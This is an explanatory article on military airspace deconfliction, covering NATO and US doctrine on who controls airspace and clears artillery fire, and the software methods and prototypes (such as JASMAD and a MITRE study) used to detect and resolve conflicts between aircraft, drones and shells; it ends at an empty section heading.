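# Automated deconfliction of aircraft and weapons in military airspace, and human oversight of it

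## What deconfliction is and who controls the airspace

In military aviation, deconfliction means arranging friendly flights and weapon trajectories so that none endangers another. It covers crewed aircraft, drones, artillery shells, rockets and missiles, since they all pass through the same airspace. Staffs have long done this with radios, maps and fixed rules, and software now does part of it.

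In a typical case, an infantry company comes under attack and asks for fire from a howitzer battery within range of the target. Two army helicopters are flying low between the guns and the enemy, a small reconnaissance drone is circling over the infantry, and a pair of jets is waiting higher up. At long range a howitzer shell climbs several thousand metres before it comes down, so it may pass through all of their altitudes. Before the battery fires, someone must check that the shell will not endanger the aircraft or friendly troops on the ground. Soldiers call this clearance of fires.

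In a US division, the people who must agree are spread across several places. The company's fire support team passes the request to fire support staff at higher headquarters. At brigade, a cell of air defence and aviation staff monitors everyone who uses the air over the brigade's ground, according to the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024). The helicopters belong to an aviation brigade with its own chain of command. The jets are under Air Force controllers at the division, or under a radar post or radar aircraft further back. If the drone belongs to special forces, someone has to find its owner too. Each of these people knows part of what is in the air, and most of the delay comes from asking them, waiting for a helicopter to move, and getting confirmation that it has moved.

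The minimum separation depends on what is in the air. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) includes a sample matrix of the separations a commander may accept, and when. The figures are notional, and the commander of each operation decides how much risk to accept.

| At risk | From | Separation | Condition for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Any military system | No risk acceptable | Never |
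| Crewed aircraft | Artillery and other indirect fire | 1 km from helicopters, 2 km from fixed-wing aircraft | Immediate fire for troops in contact, and the ground commander approves |
| Crewed aircraft | Drones | 2 km sideways and 1 km vertically | Immediate air support for troops in contact; the pilot takes responsibility for separation; the ground commander approves |
| Drones | Indirect fire | 1 km, less for small drones | The surface commander who owns the drone, or a superior, decides; for another component's drone, that component's commander must be consulted |

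A shell may pass closer to a drone than to a jet because commanders are more willing to risk a drone than a pilot. Deciding whether a battery can fire therefore requires both measurement and someone of the right rank to accept the risk, which NATO makes a command responsibility.

### What the word leaves out

In deconfliction, staff or software predict when the space kept clear around one friendly object will overlap the space around another (a conflict), and then change a time, height or route to prevent it. Collision avoidance begins when deconfliction has failed. A pilot sees the other aircraft and turns, or an airliner's warning system tells the crew to climb with less than a minute left. A shell cannot turn away, and the U.S. Air Force's *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023) points out that many small drones cannot see and avoid other aircraft. (The advisory's header gives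 the year as 2023, but its text quotes a memorandum of July 2025.) When a shell and such a drone are on course to meet, only deconfliction can prevent the collision.

Deconfliction is separate from deciding whether an unknown object is hostile. An air defence crew about to fire at an incoming drone needs to know both whether the drone is an enemy's and whether a friendly aircraft is in the interceptor's path. The two tasks are still connected. NATO notes that keeping to the published routes and zones can help to identify an aircraft, alongside IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A helicopter that strays from its route therefore loses both its separation from other traffic and one means of being identified as friendly. If it strays into a weapons free zone, where air defences may fire at anything they have not positively identified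 as friendly, its own side may shoot it down.

Deconfliction does not choose targets. The Army Joint Support Team's *Airspace as a Weapon* (2024) describes a separate targeting cycle, which produces a prioritised list for the joint force commander to approve. A weapon's path can therefore be clear even if its target is wrong.

Diplomats and journalists also use "deconfliction" to describe a telephone line between rival militaries, such as the one American and Russian officers kept open over Syria from 2015. Deconfliction of friendly traffic assumes a common commander and a good deal of shared data, which rival militaries lack.

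### Procedural and positive control

Staffs keep friendly traffic apart in two ways. Procedural control separates it using rules, zones, altitudes and times agreed in advance. Positive control relies on a controller who tracks, identifies and directs aircraft as they fly.

Under procedural control, a helicopter pilot who stays on a published route at a published height may not need to speak to anyone. The method can work without radar and with little radio traffic, so jamming and cyberattacks disrupt it less. But it wastes airspace, because a zone closed for an hour stays closed for the full hour even if the guns fire for only two minutes.

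Positive control allows more traffic through the same airspace at lower risk. But it needs radars, IFF equipment, data links, computers that turn radar returns into tracks (running estimates of each object's position, speed and identity) and controllers in continuous contact with the aircraft. Positive control fails when these fail, and NATO requires every positive-control scheme to include a way to revert to procedural control.

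The U.S. Air Force's *Airspace Control* (2021) describes the options for controlling airspace as a continuum. For a given amount of traffic, uncontrolled airspace requires few resources but carries the most risk. A standing restricted zone requires somewhat more resources and carries less risk, while full positive control requires the most resources and carries the least risk. Planners are to use their radar and radio coverage where the commander will tolerate the least risk or most needs efficiency, and to rely on standing procedures elsewhere.

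This advice doesn't fit the howitzer's airspace well. The U.S. Air Force considers procedural control effective for low-density airspace, but the air over a division in heavy fighting is crowded and is still usually managed by procedural control. According to the U.S. Air Force advisory, the Air Force's air support operations centre, which directs aircraft supporting ground troops, provides only procedural control, while the larger radar posts provide both procedural and positive control. This is partly because no controller can give instructions to an ordinary shell in flight. Traffic volume is another reason, and NATO warns that controllers may be unable to apply positive control reliably to artillery and drones at the same time as all other airspace users.

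A middle way, which NATO calls dynamic procedural control, has staff who know the situation well keep adjusting times and places inside a zone as events change. This uses airspace efficiently, but it takes so many people and so much communication that a headquarters may be able to sustain it only for a limited time. The U.S. Army's Realtime Airspace Management Suite is one attempt to automate some of that work.

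### Zones, altitudes, corridors and lines

Procedural control works through coordination measures, which are published zones, lines, routes and altitudes that define where airspace users may fly or fire. NATO lists dozens of these measures in seven categories. A few of them largely determine what happens to the battery's request.

A restricted operating zone is a block of air in which the authorities limit one or more kinds of user. Staff draw them around refuelling orbits, drop zones and artillery fire. For missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014) describes zones over the launch point and the target, and a flight corridor with set altitudes. If an artillery battery already has an active zone that covers the whole path of its shells, and helicopters have stayed out of it, much of the checking for conflicts is done before anyone asks to fire.

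The coordinating altitude is the height at which responsibility for airspace passes from one control organisation to another. The division's own control post may be in charge below it, while the air component's controllers are in charge above. It is easily confused with the coordination level, the height below which fixed-wing aircraft normally do not fly, leaving the lowest airspace mainly to helicopters. Jets may fly below the coordinating altitude, under the control of the organisation responsible there. A shell that rises through the coordinating altitude and falls back passes through airspace controlled by two organisations, and the U.S. Air Force tells users to coordinate before they fly or fire through that altitude.

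An air corridor is a route that takes friendly aircraft past their own side's air defences and ground forces at reduced risk, because others expect to find them there. Gunners have to shoot around the corridor or ask someone to clear it of aircraft first.

The fire support coordination line is a line on the ground, drawn by the land commander, that marks where other forces must coordinate their attacks with that commander because those attacks could affect land operations. Aircraft fly on both sides of it, although people sometimes mistake it for a barrier to them. The line matters to airspace control because the air support operations centre normally directs air operations short of it and up to the coordinating altitude, as the Army Joint Support Team explains. Most of the battery's conflicts arise in this airspace.

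### Who holds the authority

A joint force commander, who leads an operation's land, air and naval forces, is responsible for its airspace and normally appoints an airspace control authority to run it. This is usually the air component commander, who normally also commands area air defence. Combining the jobs makes sense because the same person then directs friendly aircraft and sets the rules for firing into the airspace they use.

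Under the U.S. Army's *Airspace Control* (2013), the airspace control authority may approve, amend or refuse a request for airspace, but it may not approve or forbid combat operations. A division assigned an area of ground does not own the airspace above it, which remains under the joint force commander. If the division commander wants to fire artillery and cannot reach agreement with an airspace control authority that objects, the joint force commander decides. This rule is sound for planning a campaign but slow when a company is under attack, so commanders try to settle priorities and acceptable risks beforehand.

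They do much of this through two daily orders from the air operations centre, the air component's main headquarters. The air tasking order assigns missions to aircraft, normally for 24 hours, and the centre normally plans each one over 72 to 96 hours, according to the Army Joint Support Team. The airspace control order lists the coordination measures in force and their times, and usually covers the same day. Army requests for airspace go from brigade to division and then to the senior army headquarters, which sends a combined plan to an army liaison detachment at the centre. Within the centre, one group of staff usually resolves conflicts while the orders are being prepared and another handles changes after they are published, according to the U.S. Air Force.

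A plan begun three days earlier does not cover an enemy who appeared five minutes ago, so the airspace control authority delegates decisions in such cases. The most important recipient in the US system is the Joint Air-Ground Integration Center, a cell in the division's command post that seats the army's fire support, air defence, aviation and airspace staff beside the Air Force's air support operations centre. When the battery's request arrives, the person who can stop the guns may be a few metres from the person who can move the jets. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center describes the cell as a technique for using existing people and systems. Its army chief and the senior Air Force director sit together and make decisions that the division commander, the air component commander and the airspace control authority have delegated to them.

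To get this control, a division's commander has to request a volume of air, justify the need and show that the staff can control it. The Army Joint Support Team argues that removing the Air Force staff from the division's command post could delay information and make air power less effective. This is advocacy, written to help Army commanders make their case, but the mechanism the team describes is plausible, because staff who no longer sat together would need to make radio calls again.

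NATO puts the air support operations centre at a corps or another suitable land headquarters, whereas the US normally puts it at the division, one level below a corps. NATO's list of airspace measures has no coordinating altitude and uses the coordination level for both purposes. The list defines the coordination level as a height for dividing control responsibilities, and a note elsewhere in the same text adds that it separates aeroplanes from helicopters. An American officer and an allied one could therefore use the same term and mean different things. The standard message for requesting airspace also has NATO and US versions, and NATO cautions that the differences may cause problems between systems.

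The NATO text is current as far as public documents show, but the public record of American doctrine is less complete. The services restrict access to the Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Airspace Control* (2023), which contains the detailed shared procedures, and began revising it in 2025. The 2014 joint manual is an older edition, and the 2021 Air Force text appears to be one too, because the U.S. Air Force advisory quotes newer wording from both publications. The older texts, including the 2013 Army manual, define airspace control by its aim, the safe, efficient and flexible use of airspace. The newer wording defines it as "the exercise of delegated authority over designated airspace and users", which emphasizes who decides. The Army manual's limit on the airspace control authority still reflects allied practice, since NATO repeated it in 2024.

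### Why drones and long-range fires strain the system

These procedures were developed for a moderate number of aircraft with pilots who could talk and look out of the window. Small drones are hard to see, may give little or no radar or radio signature, and fly mostly in the low-altitude airspace that the division controls. According to the U.S. Air Force, planners usually leave them off the air tasking order unless their planned altitudes could cause a conflict. This saves the air operations centre an unmanageable amount of paperwork, but the daily order therefore does not list every drone near the gunners' target.

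A drone that loses its radio link can also leave its plan without anyone deciding that it should. It then flies a programmed profile, which may have it circle while it tries to reconnect, divert to another airfield or go home. Planners have to allow for that path in advance because the operator can no longer change it. NATO adds that large drones can stay airborne long enough for one mission to span several daily orders.

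Drones typically need less room than crewed aircraft, and satellite navigation lets them stay within small cells of a map grid. The U.S. Air Force reports that this let planners fit significantly more users into confined airspace during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. But these drones typically have no other source of navigation, so an enemy who jams the satellite signal makes it harder to keep them separated from other users.

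Measures that help air defenders identify friendly aircraft can make it harder to keep those aircraft apart. NATO suggests that smaller drones use the low-level routes set aside for slow army aircraft, partly because air defenders can more easily recognise a drone on a known route as friendly. France entered a formal reservation, warning that sharing these routes with drones could endanger helicopter formations.

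Long-range fires are also harder to coordinate. Short-range howitzer fire may stay inside one division's airspace, but a rocket or cruise missile can cross the coordinating altitude, the fire support coordination line and the boundary between two components. Each crossing may add a headquarters that has to agree. NATO notes that cruise missile routes at sea can rarely avoid the airspace over an amphibious force entirely, so planners have to keep that force's aircraft flying around the launches.

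Loitering munitions circle like drones until they find a target, then dive on it like shells, so they fit neither the rules for aircraft nor those for artillery. If staff treat one as an aircraft, it needs a route, an altitude and perhaps an entry in the daily orders. If they treat it as artillery, it needs clearance before launch, but that clearance covers a shell's flight of a minute or so, and a loitering munition may circle for much longer. The U.S. Air Force lists how to treat these weapons as an open question, along with how to set the coordination level for them and what technology controllers will need.

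Officers disagree about whether existing doctrine can handle the problem. Some joint planners now describe the airspace between the ground forces and the coordinating altitude as a separate layer, the "air littoral", implying that it needs its own arrangements. The U.S. Air Force rejects the term. It holds that all airspace already has an owner under existing doctrine, and that the difficulty is managing the number of things flying in it, especially enemy drones. The Air Force has an institutional interest in this position, because control of a new layer might pass to the Army. Its case is strongest on the tools for managing airspace, because zones, routes and altitudes can describe a drone's flight as well as a helicopter's. Its case is weaker on authority, because the advisory itself lists as unsettled the question of who has the power to prevent friendly fire when crewed aircraft, drones,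 loitering munitions and artillery come into conflict.

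## How software detects a conflict between an aircraft and a weapon

When the battery asks to fire, the software that helps with clearance has to predict where the shell and each friendly aircraft will be over the next minute or so, and whether any aircraft will come too close to the shell. Their paths can cross on a map without danger. A helicopter can fly through a point that a shell passed twenty seconds earlier without danger from that shell, and a drone can circle under the line of fire while the shell passes 3 km above it.

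Each aircraft or weapon has a protected volume, which is the space around its predicted position that must stay clear, including a margin for error. A conflict is a predicted overlap between two of these volumes in three-dimensional space at the same time. A loss of separation, by contrast, occurs when two objects actually come closer than the rules allow.

Most of the mathematics comes from civil air traffic research. Karr and Vivona, who worked on a NASA tool for pilots who keep their own separation, describe the usual civil method in *Conflict Detection Using Variable Four-Dimensional Uncertainty Bounds to Control Missed Alerts* (2006). Each aircraft sits at the centre of a cylinder. The cylinder's radius is the required horizontal separation, and its top and bottom are each the required vertical separation away from the aircraft. Two aircraft lose separation when one enters the other's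 cylinder. Software can get the same answer by halving the radius and height of both cylinders and checking whether they overlap.

Civil controllers need separate sideways and vertical distances because airliners fly at set altitudes that depend on their direction. Military missions don't routinely do so, and Gerasch (2000), in *Four-Dimensional Airspace Deconfliction*, a study at the American research organisation MITRE, concluded that a "simple proximity test" would probably be enough for them. Such a test uses one minimum distance in every direction. Pelegrín and Cerulli (2024), in *Aircraft conflict resolution*, give the condition for keeping two aircraft apart, which with a time limit added is:

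|a(t) − b(t)| ≥ D, for every time t from now to the look-ahead limit

Here a(t) and b(t) are the predicted positions of the two objects, the bars stand for the distance between them, and D is the minimum safe distance. The look-ahead limit is how far into the future the software checks. If the distance falls below D at any time before that limit, there is a conflict.

If both objects fly straight at constant speed, the software only has to check the moment when they are closest. Let r be the position of one object relative to the other now, and v its relative velocity. The time of closest approach, c, is then:

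c = −(r · v) / |v|²

The distance at that moment is d = |r + vc|. If d is less than D, the objects lose separation earlier, at time c − √(D² − d²) / |v|. For example, two drones that start 1,000 m apart and close head-on at 50 m/s, with their paths offset sideways by 30 m, come closest after 20 s, at a distance of 30 m. If D is 50 m, they lose separation at 19.2 s.

A shell follows a curve, so the formula does not apply to its whole flight. Software can cut the curve into short pieces, treat each piece as straight, and test them one by one.

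### From a predicted path to an alert

The software first predicts the path of each object. For a shell, it needs the gun's position, the barrel's direction and elevation, and the shell's speed as it leaves the barrel. For an aircraft, it can use the planned route or assume that the aircraft will hold its present course and speed. Karr and Vivona store each predicted path as a list of points, each with a position, an altitude and a time, and place the points closer together where the aircraft turns or changes speed.

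The software then adds margins, because aircraft rarely fly exactly as predicted. An aircraft can be too high or low, left or right of its path, or early or late. Karr and Vivona give each kind of error its own margin and let the margins change along the route. For example, the margin below an airliner's path widens before the expected start of its descent, in case the crew begins early. The margin above stays narrow so that an aircraft flying level overhead does not set off an alert. Together the margins form a tube around the path, and at any moment the aircraft should be somewhere in one short section of it.

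Checking every tube against every other takes a lot of computing, because N objects form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Joint Airspace Management and Deconfliction (JASMAD)* (2009), a report on prototype airspace software, planners in the main combat phase of the Iraq war used an average of 1,200 coordination measures for each day's airspace control order, and changed the order about 12 times a day. A set of 1,200 measures contains about 719,000 pairs, not counting any that involve shells.

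Most of those pairs are far apart, and a rough test can rule them out. The software draws a rectangular box around each object's path and records the earliest and latest times the object is inside it. If two boxes do not overlap, or their times do not, the objects cannot be in conflict. Bak and Hobbs (2019) arrange such four-dimensional boxes in a tree, with large boxes containing smaller ones, so that one comparison can rule out a whole group of objects. Pairs that overlap in both space and time still need the detailed test, because the paths inside the boxes may never come close.

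*Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Against Operator-Conditioned Weather Hazards* (2026) describes a version of the detailed test designed for aircraft and bad weather. The test represents both the aircraft's tube and the hazard as solid shapes with triangular faces, and calculates whether they share any space. If they do, it checks whether the aircraft could be in that space while the hazard is active. Software could check a zone closed for artillery in the same way. Two moving objects are harder to check, because their tubes may cross even if the objects pass the crossing point at different times. The software then has to divide both tubes into short sections and compare times section by section.

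Finally, the software reports which objects are in conflict, and when and where their protected volumes will first overlap. Staff or other software can then choose which of the objects should move or wait.

### A shell and a drone

Suppose the battery fires a shell that lands 15 km away after 60 s. For simplicity, assume no air resistance and a target at the same height as the gun. The shell travels 250 m horizontally every second. Its height after t seconds is gt(T − t)/2, where T is the total flight time and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). It peaks halfway through the flight, at gT²/8, or about 4,400 m.

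Two crossings of a line of fire can look equally dangerous on a flat map but have very different vertical separations. For example, a drone flying at 1,600 m might cross the line of fire at a right angle, 1.5 km from the gun. The shell reaches that point 6 s after firing, at a height of about 1,590 m, so if the drone is there at that moment, the shell will pass about 10 m below it. If the same drone crossed at mid-range, the shell would pass about 2,800 m above it.

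Suppose the drone's protected volume is a box that extends 300 m from it in every direction. At 40 m/s, this 600 m box takes 15 s to cross the line, blocking it at that point. The shell takes 2.4 s to fly through the box. Because the shell also needs time to reach the box, the battery has to hold its fire from about 15 s before the drone reaches the line until about 3 s after, or just over 17 s in all.

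Whether the drone conflicts with the shell depends on where it crosses as well as when. At 1,600 m, it can conflict only near the two points where the shell climbs and falls through that height. With the 300 m margin, the stretches around these points make up about 2.5 km of the 15 km line, and the drone can cross the other 12.5 km at any time.

Another option is to close the whole line up to the shell's peak height. This closes a space 15 km long, 600 m wide and 4,400 m high, or about 40 cubic kilometres. A drone at 1,600 m may not cross it anywhere, so the crossing at mid-range counts as a conflict despite its 2,800 m of clearance. The advantage, as with other procedural control, is that staff don't need to know where any drone is, as long as every operator has received the order to stay out and obeys it.

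Air resistance makes a real shell fall more steeply than it climbed, and wind pushes it off the line. Accounting for these effects would change the heights in this example but not the method.

### Zones, moving volumes and probabilities

The wall is an example of the fixed-zone method. Software compares two published zones and reports a conflict if their outlines overlap on the map, their altitude ranges overlap, and both are active at the same time. The method suits planning a day ahead, when nobody knows exactly where an aircraft will be at a given minute. But it wastes space as well as time. A tanker's refuelling orbit may be tens of kilometres long with a single aircraft in it, and the software will still report a conflict for a jet that wants to cross the empty end.

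With moving volumes, the software moves a protected volume along each object's predicted path, as in the shell-and-drone example. This keeps open most of the airspace that a fixed zone would close. However, safety then depends on the predictions, because a drone that arrives 20 s late is outside the volume the software checked.

Some designs fall between the two. Thompson, Xu and Wei (2023), in *A Framework for Operational Volume Generation for Urban Air Mobility Strategic Deconfliction*, divide a civil drone's route into a chain of volumes, each active for a short time. They size each volume by simulating between 500 and 2,000 flights with slightly different starting positions and speeds, adding noise to imitate wind and satellite navigation errors, and enclosing the results. Neighbouring volumes overlap in time, so an aircraft running slightly early or late is still inside one of them.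 In one of their examples each volume lasts 60 s. That is reasonable for a delivery drone, but a volume covering 60 s of a shell's flight would close the whole line again, so volumes for shells would have to last only a few seconds each. Henderson, Marston and Sacharny propose a related lane-based system that would schedule artillery rounds as well as crewed aircraft and drones.

A third method replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability of conflict. *Probabilistic Estimation of Rare Random Collisions in 3-Space* (Holzmann, 2009), a thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school, describes three ways to estimate this probability, which need different data. If records exist of many similar flights, an analyst can divide the number of collisions by the number of flights. If software has good tracks for both objects, it can find their closest approach and calculate the chance of a collision,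 allowing for errors in the tracks, as satellite operators do. If nobody knows exactly where the aircraft are, the analyst can use a method from the physics of gases, which treats shells and aircraft as particles that collide at random.

Holzmann chose the gas method to estimate the chance of a collision between artillery shells and aeroplanes. In its basic form, the method calculates the volume of air an aircraft sweeps out relative to the moving shells, then multiplies it by the average number of shells per cubic kilometre to get the expected number of collisions, m. The chance of at least one collision is 1 − e^(−m). Holzmann extended the method to account for changes in a shell's speed and direction along its arc, and put the result into a spreadsheet that staff could use. The scenarios he ran supported the existing policy of strict deconfliction.

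That finding bears on an old argument against deconfliction that soldiers call "big sky, little bullet", which holds that the sky is so large and a shell so small that a shell will almost never hit an aircraft. Gerasch found this attitude still common among the military audiences he dealt with in 2000. The argument may well be right about a single shell, but the risk grows with the number fired. If each shell had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting an aircraft, a force that fired 10,000 shells would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one hit.

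The gas method is less useful for deciding whether to fire a particular shell. It averages over all the places where an aircraft might be, and it assumes that nobody steers to avoid anybody else. Once staff know that a drone will be 1.5 km in front of the gun in six seconds, the average no longer matters. To support that decision, the software needs tracks and a calculation like the one for satellites, and a commander has to set the maximum acceptable risk.

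### Two early prototypes

The MITRE study began in June 1998, with the US Navy as its main customer. It examined how to send aircraft and cruise missiles against targets that might move within minutes, when staff had allocated airspace one to three days earlier. Gerasch and his colleagues argued that a new mission often needed to avoid only the aircraft flying in an air corridor, not the whole corridor. Software should therefore compare routes with each other, minute by minute, and ignore the zones.

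The team started from a civil system, the User Request Evaluation Tool, which predicted the paths of airliners, warned controllers of future losses of separation and let them test changes to a flight plan. A 1997 demonstration aboard the command ship USS *Coronado* had been well received. The team spent the first full year adding military maps and flight plans to the tool, then abandoned it. It used an old programming language and operating system, and assumptions about civil traffic were built in throughout.

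In 2000 the team built a second prototype on MITRE's software for displaying an air tasking order. When a user typed in a new route, a separate program compared it with the existing routes, two at a time, and reported where any came too close to each other. That program could also run on its own and respond to requests from other military systems. Like the civil tool, it used separate vertical and sideways distances, although Gerasch thought the military could do without them.

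The study found that the military had no agreed separation distances for software to apply, and Gerasch suggested that they might have to differ by type of aircraft and weapon. It also found that predictions could be simpler than civil ones, because software could predict each aircraft's position from its route and expected speed, and correct the prediction only when the aircraft had strayed well away from it. Secrecy was a harder problem, because the prototype assumed access to every active mission's route, which a real system might not get. No Navy programme had responsibility for this kind of deconfliction. The idea was plausible and the prototype ran in demonstrations, but the team reported no measurements of how many conflicts it missed or how many false alerts it gave, so its reliability was unknown.

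JASMAD took the other approach and compared zones. An in-house team at the Air Force Research Laboratory worked on its prototype from 2004 to 2008, while Northrop Grumman developed the main system with the same conflict detection code. Standard US military messages allow nine shapes of airspace, including circles, corridors, orbits, polygons and the fan-shaped areas that a radar covers. Each is a flat outline with a floor and a ceiling. The program could therefore discard pairs of zones whose altitudes or times did not overlap, then compare the remaining outlines in two dimensions.

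The team first tried to write an exact test for each combination of shapes. The test for two circles was easy because they overlap when the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. The fan shape was so awkward to test that the programmers turned every outline into a polygon and checked whether the polygons intersected. A polygon drawn inside a circle leaves out thin slices at the edge, where the software could miss a real conflict. The programmers therefore moved the corners outwards until the polygon enclosed the whole curve, and accepted a few false alerts.

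Speed was the other difficulty. The test file held 717 zones, which make about 257,000 pairs. The first version ran for several minutes before the team stopped it. Drawing a box around each zone did not help enough, because the box around a long, bent corridor contains much empty space and overlaps almost everything. When the programmers gave each segment of a corridor its own box, the check took 81 s. They then had the program work out a segment's detailed outline only when its box overlapped another, and stop checking a pair of zones as soon as it found a conflict between them. This cut the time to just under 5 s.

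For weapons, the team drew a simulated arc as a chain of closely spaced points and checked whether any point fell inside an active zone. They demonstrated this at a coalition exercise, which the report dates to 2005 in one place and 2006 in another. The method needed no new detection code, but it can miss a conflict if the points are too far apart. The shell in the worked example leaves the gun at about 390 m/s, so points one second apart could skip over a narrow corridor.

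The report also describes other weaknesses. The code converted distances into degrees of longitude as if every zone lay on the equator. At 60° north, a circular zone would be half as wide from east to west as it should be, so the software could miss an aircraft inside its edge. The software also did not distinguish altitudes above the ground from altitudes above sea level, so it could miss a conflict over high terrain. It put no buffer around zones, because the users who tried it had not asked for one.

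The Air Force Research Laboratory also had trial results for JASMAD. At a 2007 NATO exercise in Norway, 27 of 31 attempts to exchange airspace data with other systems succeeded fully. At the Naval Postgraduate School, ten experienced users tried JASMAD and did significantly better when they repeated similar tasks a week later. These are good signs for a planning tool, but they concern data exchange and ease of use, not how well JASMAD detects conflicts. The team also compared JASMAD's results with those of the Air Force's existing system. Agreement between two programs is reassuring, though both may make the same mistake.

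### Aircraft and weapons that change course

All of these methods assume that an object will follow its predicted path within a margin. An ordinary shell comes close to doing so, but aircraft are less predictable. Karr and Vivona excluded the case in which a pilot begins a new manoeuvre after the prediction, because allowing for every such choice was beyond the scope of their work.

Straight-line predictions can miss even a planned turn. Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, suggest that software should test an aircraft's intended course as well as its present one. They also propose a traffic rule under which an aircraft that is not in conflict may not turn, climb or change speed if doing so would create a conflict. The rule is sensible for civil drones, but a helicopter pilot under fire will turn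 even if that creates a conflict.

If the software cannot predict which way an aircraft will turn, it can protect every place the aircraft could reach. JASMAD's designers displayed a simple version of this, a circle around each track whose size depended on the aircraft's speed and a chosen time interval. In the worked example, the drone can fly 240 m in the 6 s between firing and the dangerous point, so the 300 m margin roughly covers any turn it might make. At 54 s after firing, the shell falls back through 1,600 m near the target. By then the drone could be more than 2 km in any direction from its position at firing. A circle that large would block most of the area around the target, so staff need either the drone's plan or a promise from its operator to keep to it.

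Some guided missiles are more predictable than others. A cruise missile on a programmed route is about as predictable as an aircraft with a flight plan, until someone gives it a new target. An air defence interceptor steers towards a target that may be manoeuvring to escape, so its path depends partly on what the target does. Before launch, software can only set aside the whole region where the interception might take place.

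A loitering munition circles until someone selects a target, then dives at it. A fixed zone around its orbit is enough while it circles, but the dive could start from any point on the orbit and end at any target within reach. Protecting every possible dive would close all the airspace between the orbit and the ground for as long as the munition stays up. If staff wait until someone selects a target, they have only a small volume to protect, but may have only seconds to clear it.

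*Protection of Aircraft* (Larson, 2019) describes prototype software for space launches in which the rocket fails and leaves its planned path. Within seconds, the software uses the rocket's last known state to predict how it might fly on, break up and fall. It then calculates which volumes of air are dangerous to aircraft at each time, to give pilots as long as possible to leave. Similar software could compute a volume around a missile that had gone off course, or a loitering munition at the start of its dive. This would only partly solve the military problem, because rocket launches are scheduled, while a division may have many munitions in the air at once, and an interceptor's flight may be over before a warning reaches the cockpit.

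### Margins, missed conflicts and false alerts

Widening the margin helps the software catch more real conflicts, but it also produces more false alerts, which are warnings about aircraft that would have passed safely. Narrowing it has the opposite effect. More accurate predictions can reduce both missed conflicts and false alerts.

In the worked example, the drone blocks the line for 15 s with a 300 m margin and for 50 s with the 1 km margin from NATO's sample matrix. If ten such drones crossed the same stretch one after another in ten minutes, they would block the line for two and a half minutes with the 300 m margin and for more than eight minutes with the 1 km margin.

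Karr and Vivona argue that a missed conflict is likely to do far more harm than a single false alert, so they accept more false alerts. Their software reports a conflict if two aircraft could lose separation anywhere within their margins, even when the most likely paths stay well apart. The argument is strong for airliners, where a false alert usually wastes a little fuel and time. It is weaker for an artillery battery, because infantry under attack may be depending on the shells, and a false alert that holds up the guns can also lead to deaths.

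Recent work tries to set margins from measured errors instead of habit. The 2026 weather study calculates the tube's radius from the estimated error in the aircraft's position, and lets the user choose how many standard deviations to allow for its arrival time. If the drone's arrival time at the line has a standard deviation of 5 s, allowing two standard deviations adds 10 s to each end of the 15 s block, making it 35 s long. The study uses one radius for the whole tube, which is simpler than the variable margins of Karr and Vivona but fits less well if errors grow the further ahead the software predicts.

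Rahman and colleagues simulated pairs of slow civil drones at the same height to measure how random errors in reported position or speed affect conflict detection. Each drone had a protected radius of 50 m, and the software checked for conflicts up to 15 s ahead. When a drone was exactly 15 s from entering the other's protected circle, the software detected the conflict only 47% of the time with position errors and 48% with speed errors. At that limit, about half of the errors made the conflict seem slightly more than 15 s away, so the software did not yet report it. The chance of detection rises as the drones approach each other.

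Glancing conflicts are more worrying. If two drones will pass 45 m apart and the limit is 50 m, a small error can make the pass look safe even when the drones are already close to each other. For this case, Rahman and colleagues calculated the chance that the software would miss the conflict on every update until separation was lost. The chance was 0.319% with a look-ahead of 5 s, 0.089% with 6 s and 0.025% with 7 s. A longer look-ahead helps because it gives the software more updates in which to detect the conflict.

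The pattern in these percentages is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The calculation assumes that the error in each update is independent of the last, but satellite navigation errors often persist from one second to the next. A drone that reports its position 20 m too far left may keep doing so, and repeated checks then help much less. The paper also defines its 30 m position error inconsistently, in one place as a radius that contains 95% of reports and in another as a standard deviation, which would be a much larger error.

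The pattern also works poorly for artillery. Two drones can keep checking for a conflict as they approach each other, and either can still turn after several missed detections. An artillery battery has to rely on the checks it makes before it fires. After that, only the aircraft can change course, and in the worked example its operator would have six seconds to receive a warning and act on it.

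## How software resolves conflicts and plans around them

After software finds a conflict between a shell and a drone, resolving it means choosing whether the drone or the battery firing the shell changes its plan. An aircraft can often change its route, altitude or timing. A battery can change its plan only before it fires, by waiting, using a higher or lower firing angle if the range allows, or leaving the mission to another battery.

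Some software only tests changes that staff suggest, while other software proposes its own. To do so, it must search for changes that work and compare them. The search is a technical problem, but the comparison includes decisions that belong to commanders, such as how long infantry under attack should wait so that a drone can stay on its route.

### Planning, replanning and last-second avoidance

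Software has the most options when it plans before a mission. It can move take-off times, redraw routes and shift zones, and staff have hours to consult the affected units. But the plan depends on estimates of where everyone will be the next day.

Replanning during a mission starts from everyone's current position. There are fewer choices than before the mission, because an aircraft may be short of fuel or too close to turn in time, and each change has to reach a pilot or drone operator. The battery's request for clearance requires this kind of replanning because the enemy appeared after the daily orders came out.

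Last-second avoidance happens on board, with little or no time to consult anyone or to check whether a turn leads towards a third aircraft.

Software can replan quickly. In *Plan-and-Avoid*, Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi (2026) tested software for an aircraft that has lost its engine and must glide to a landing. The software plans the glide, finds which other aircraft would come too close, and works out how each of them should move. In simulations based on real traffic around Washington, D.C., the slowest response took 5.7 s, including 1 s for messages to travel both ways. That may be quick enough for aircraft, but it would take almost all of the 6 s that the drone's operator had in the earlier example.

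Planners can also deliberately leave some conflicts to be resolved in flight. *Scheduling safe movement of air traffic in crowded air spaces* (Hildum and Smith, 2012) describes a planner for air campaigns that can either keep every pair of aircraft apart for their entire flights, or let a limited number pass near each other and give each a list of the others it may have to avoid. The second option makes sense when the plan is likely to slip anyway and the aircraft can avoid each other. It does not work for shells, or for the many small drones that cannot see and avoid other traffic.

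### How fixing one conflict creates another

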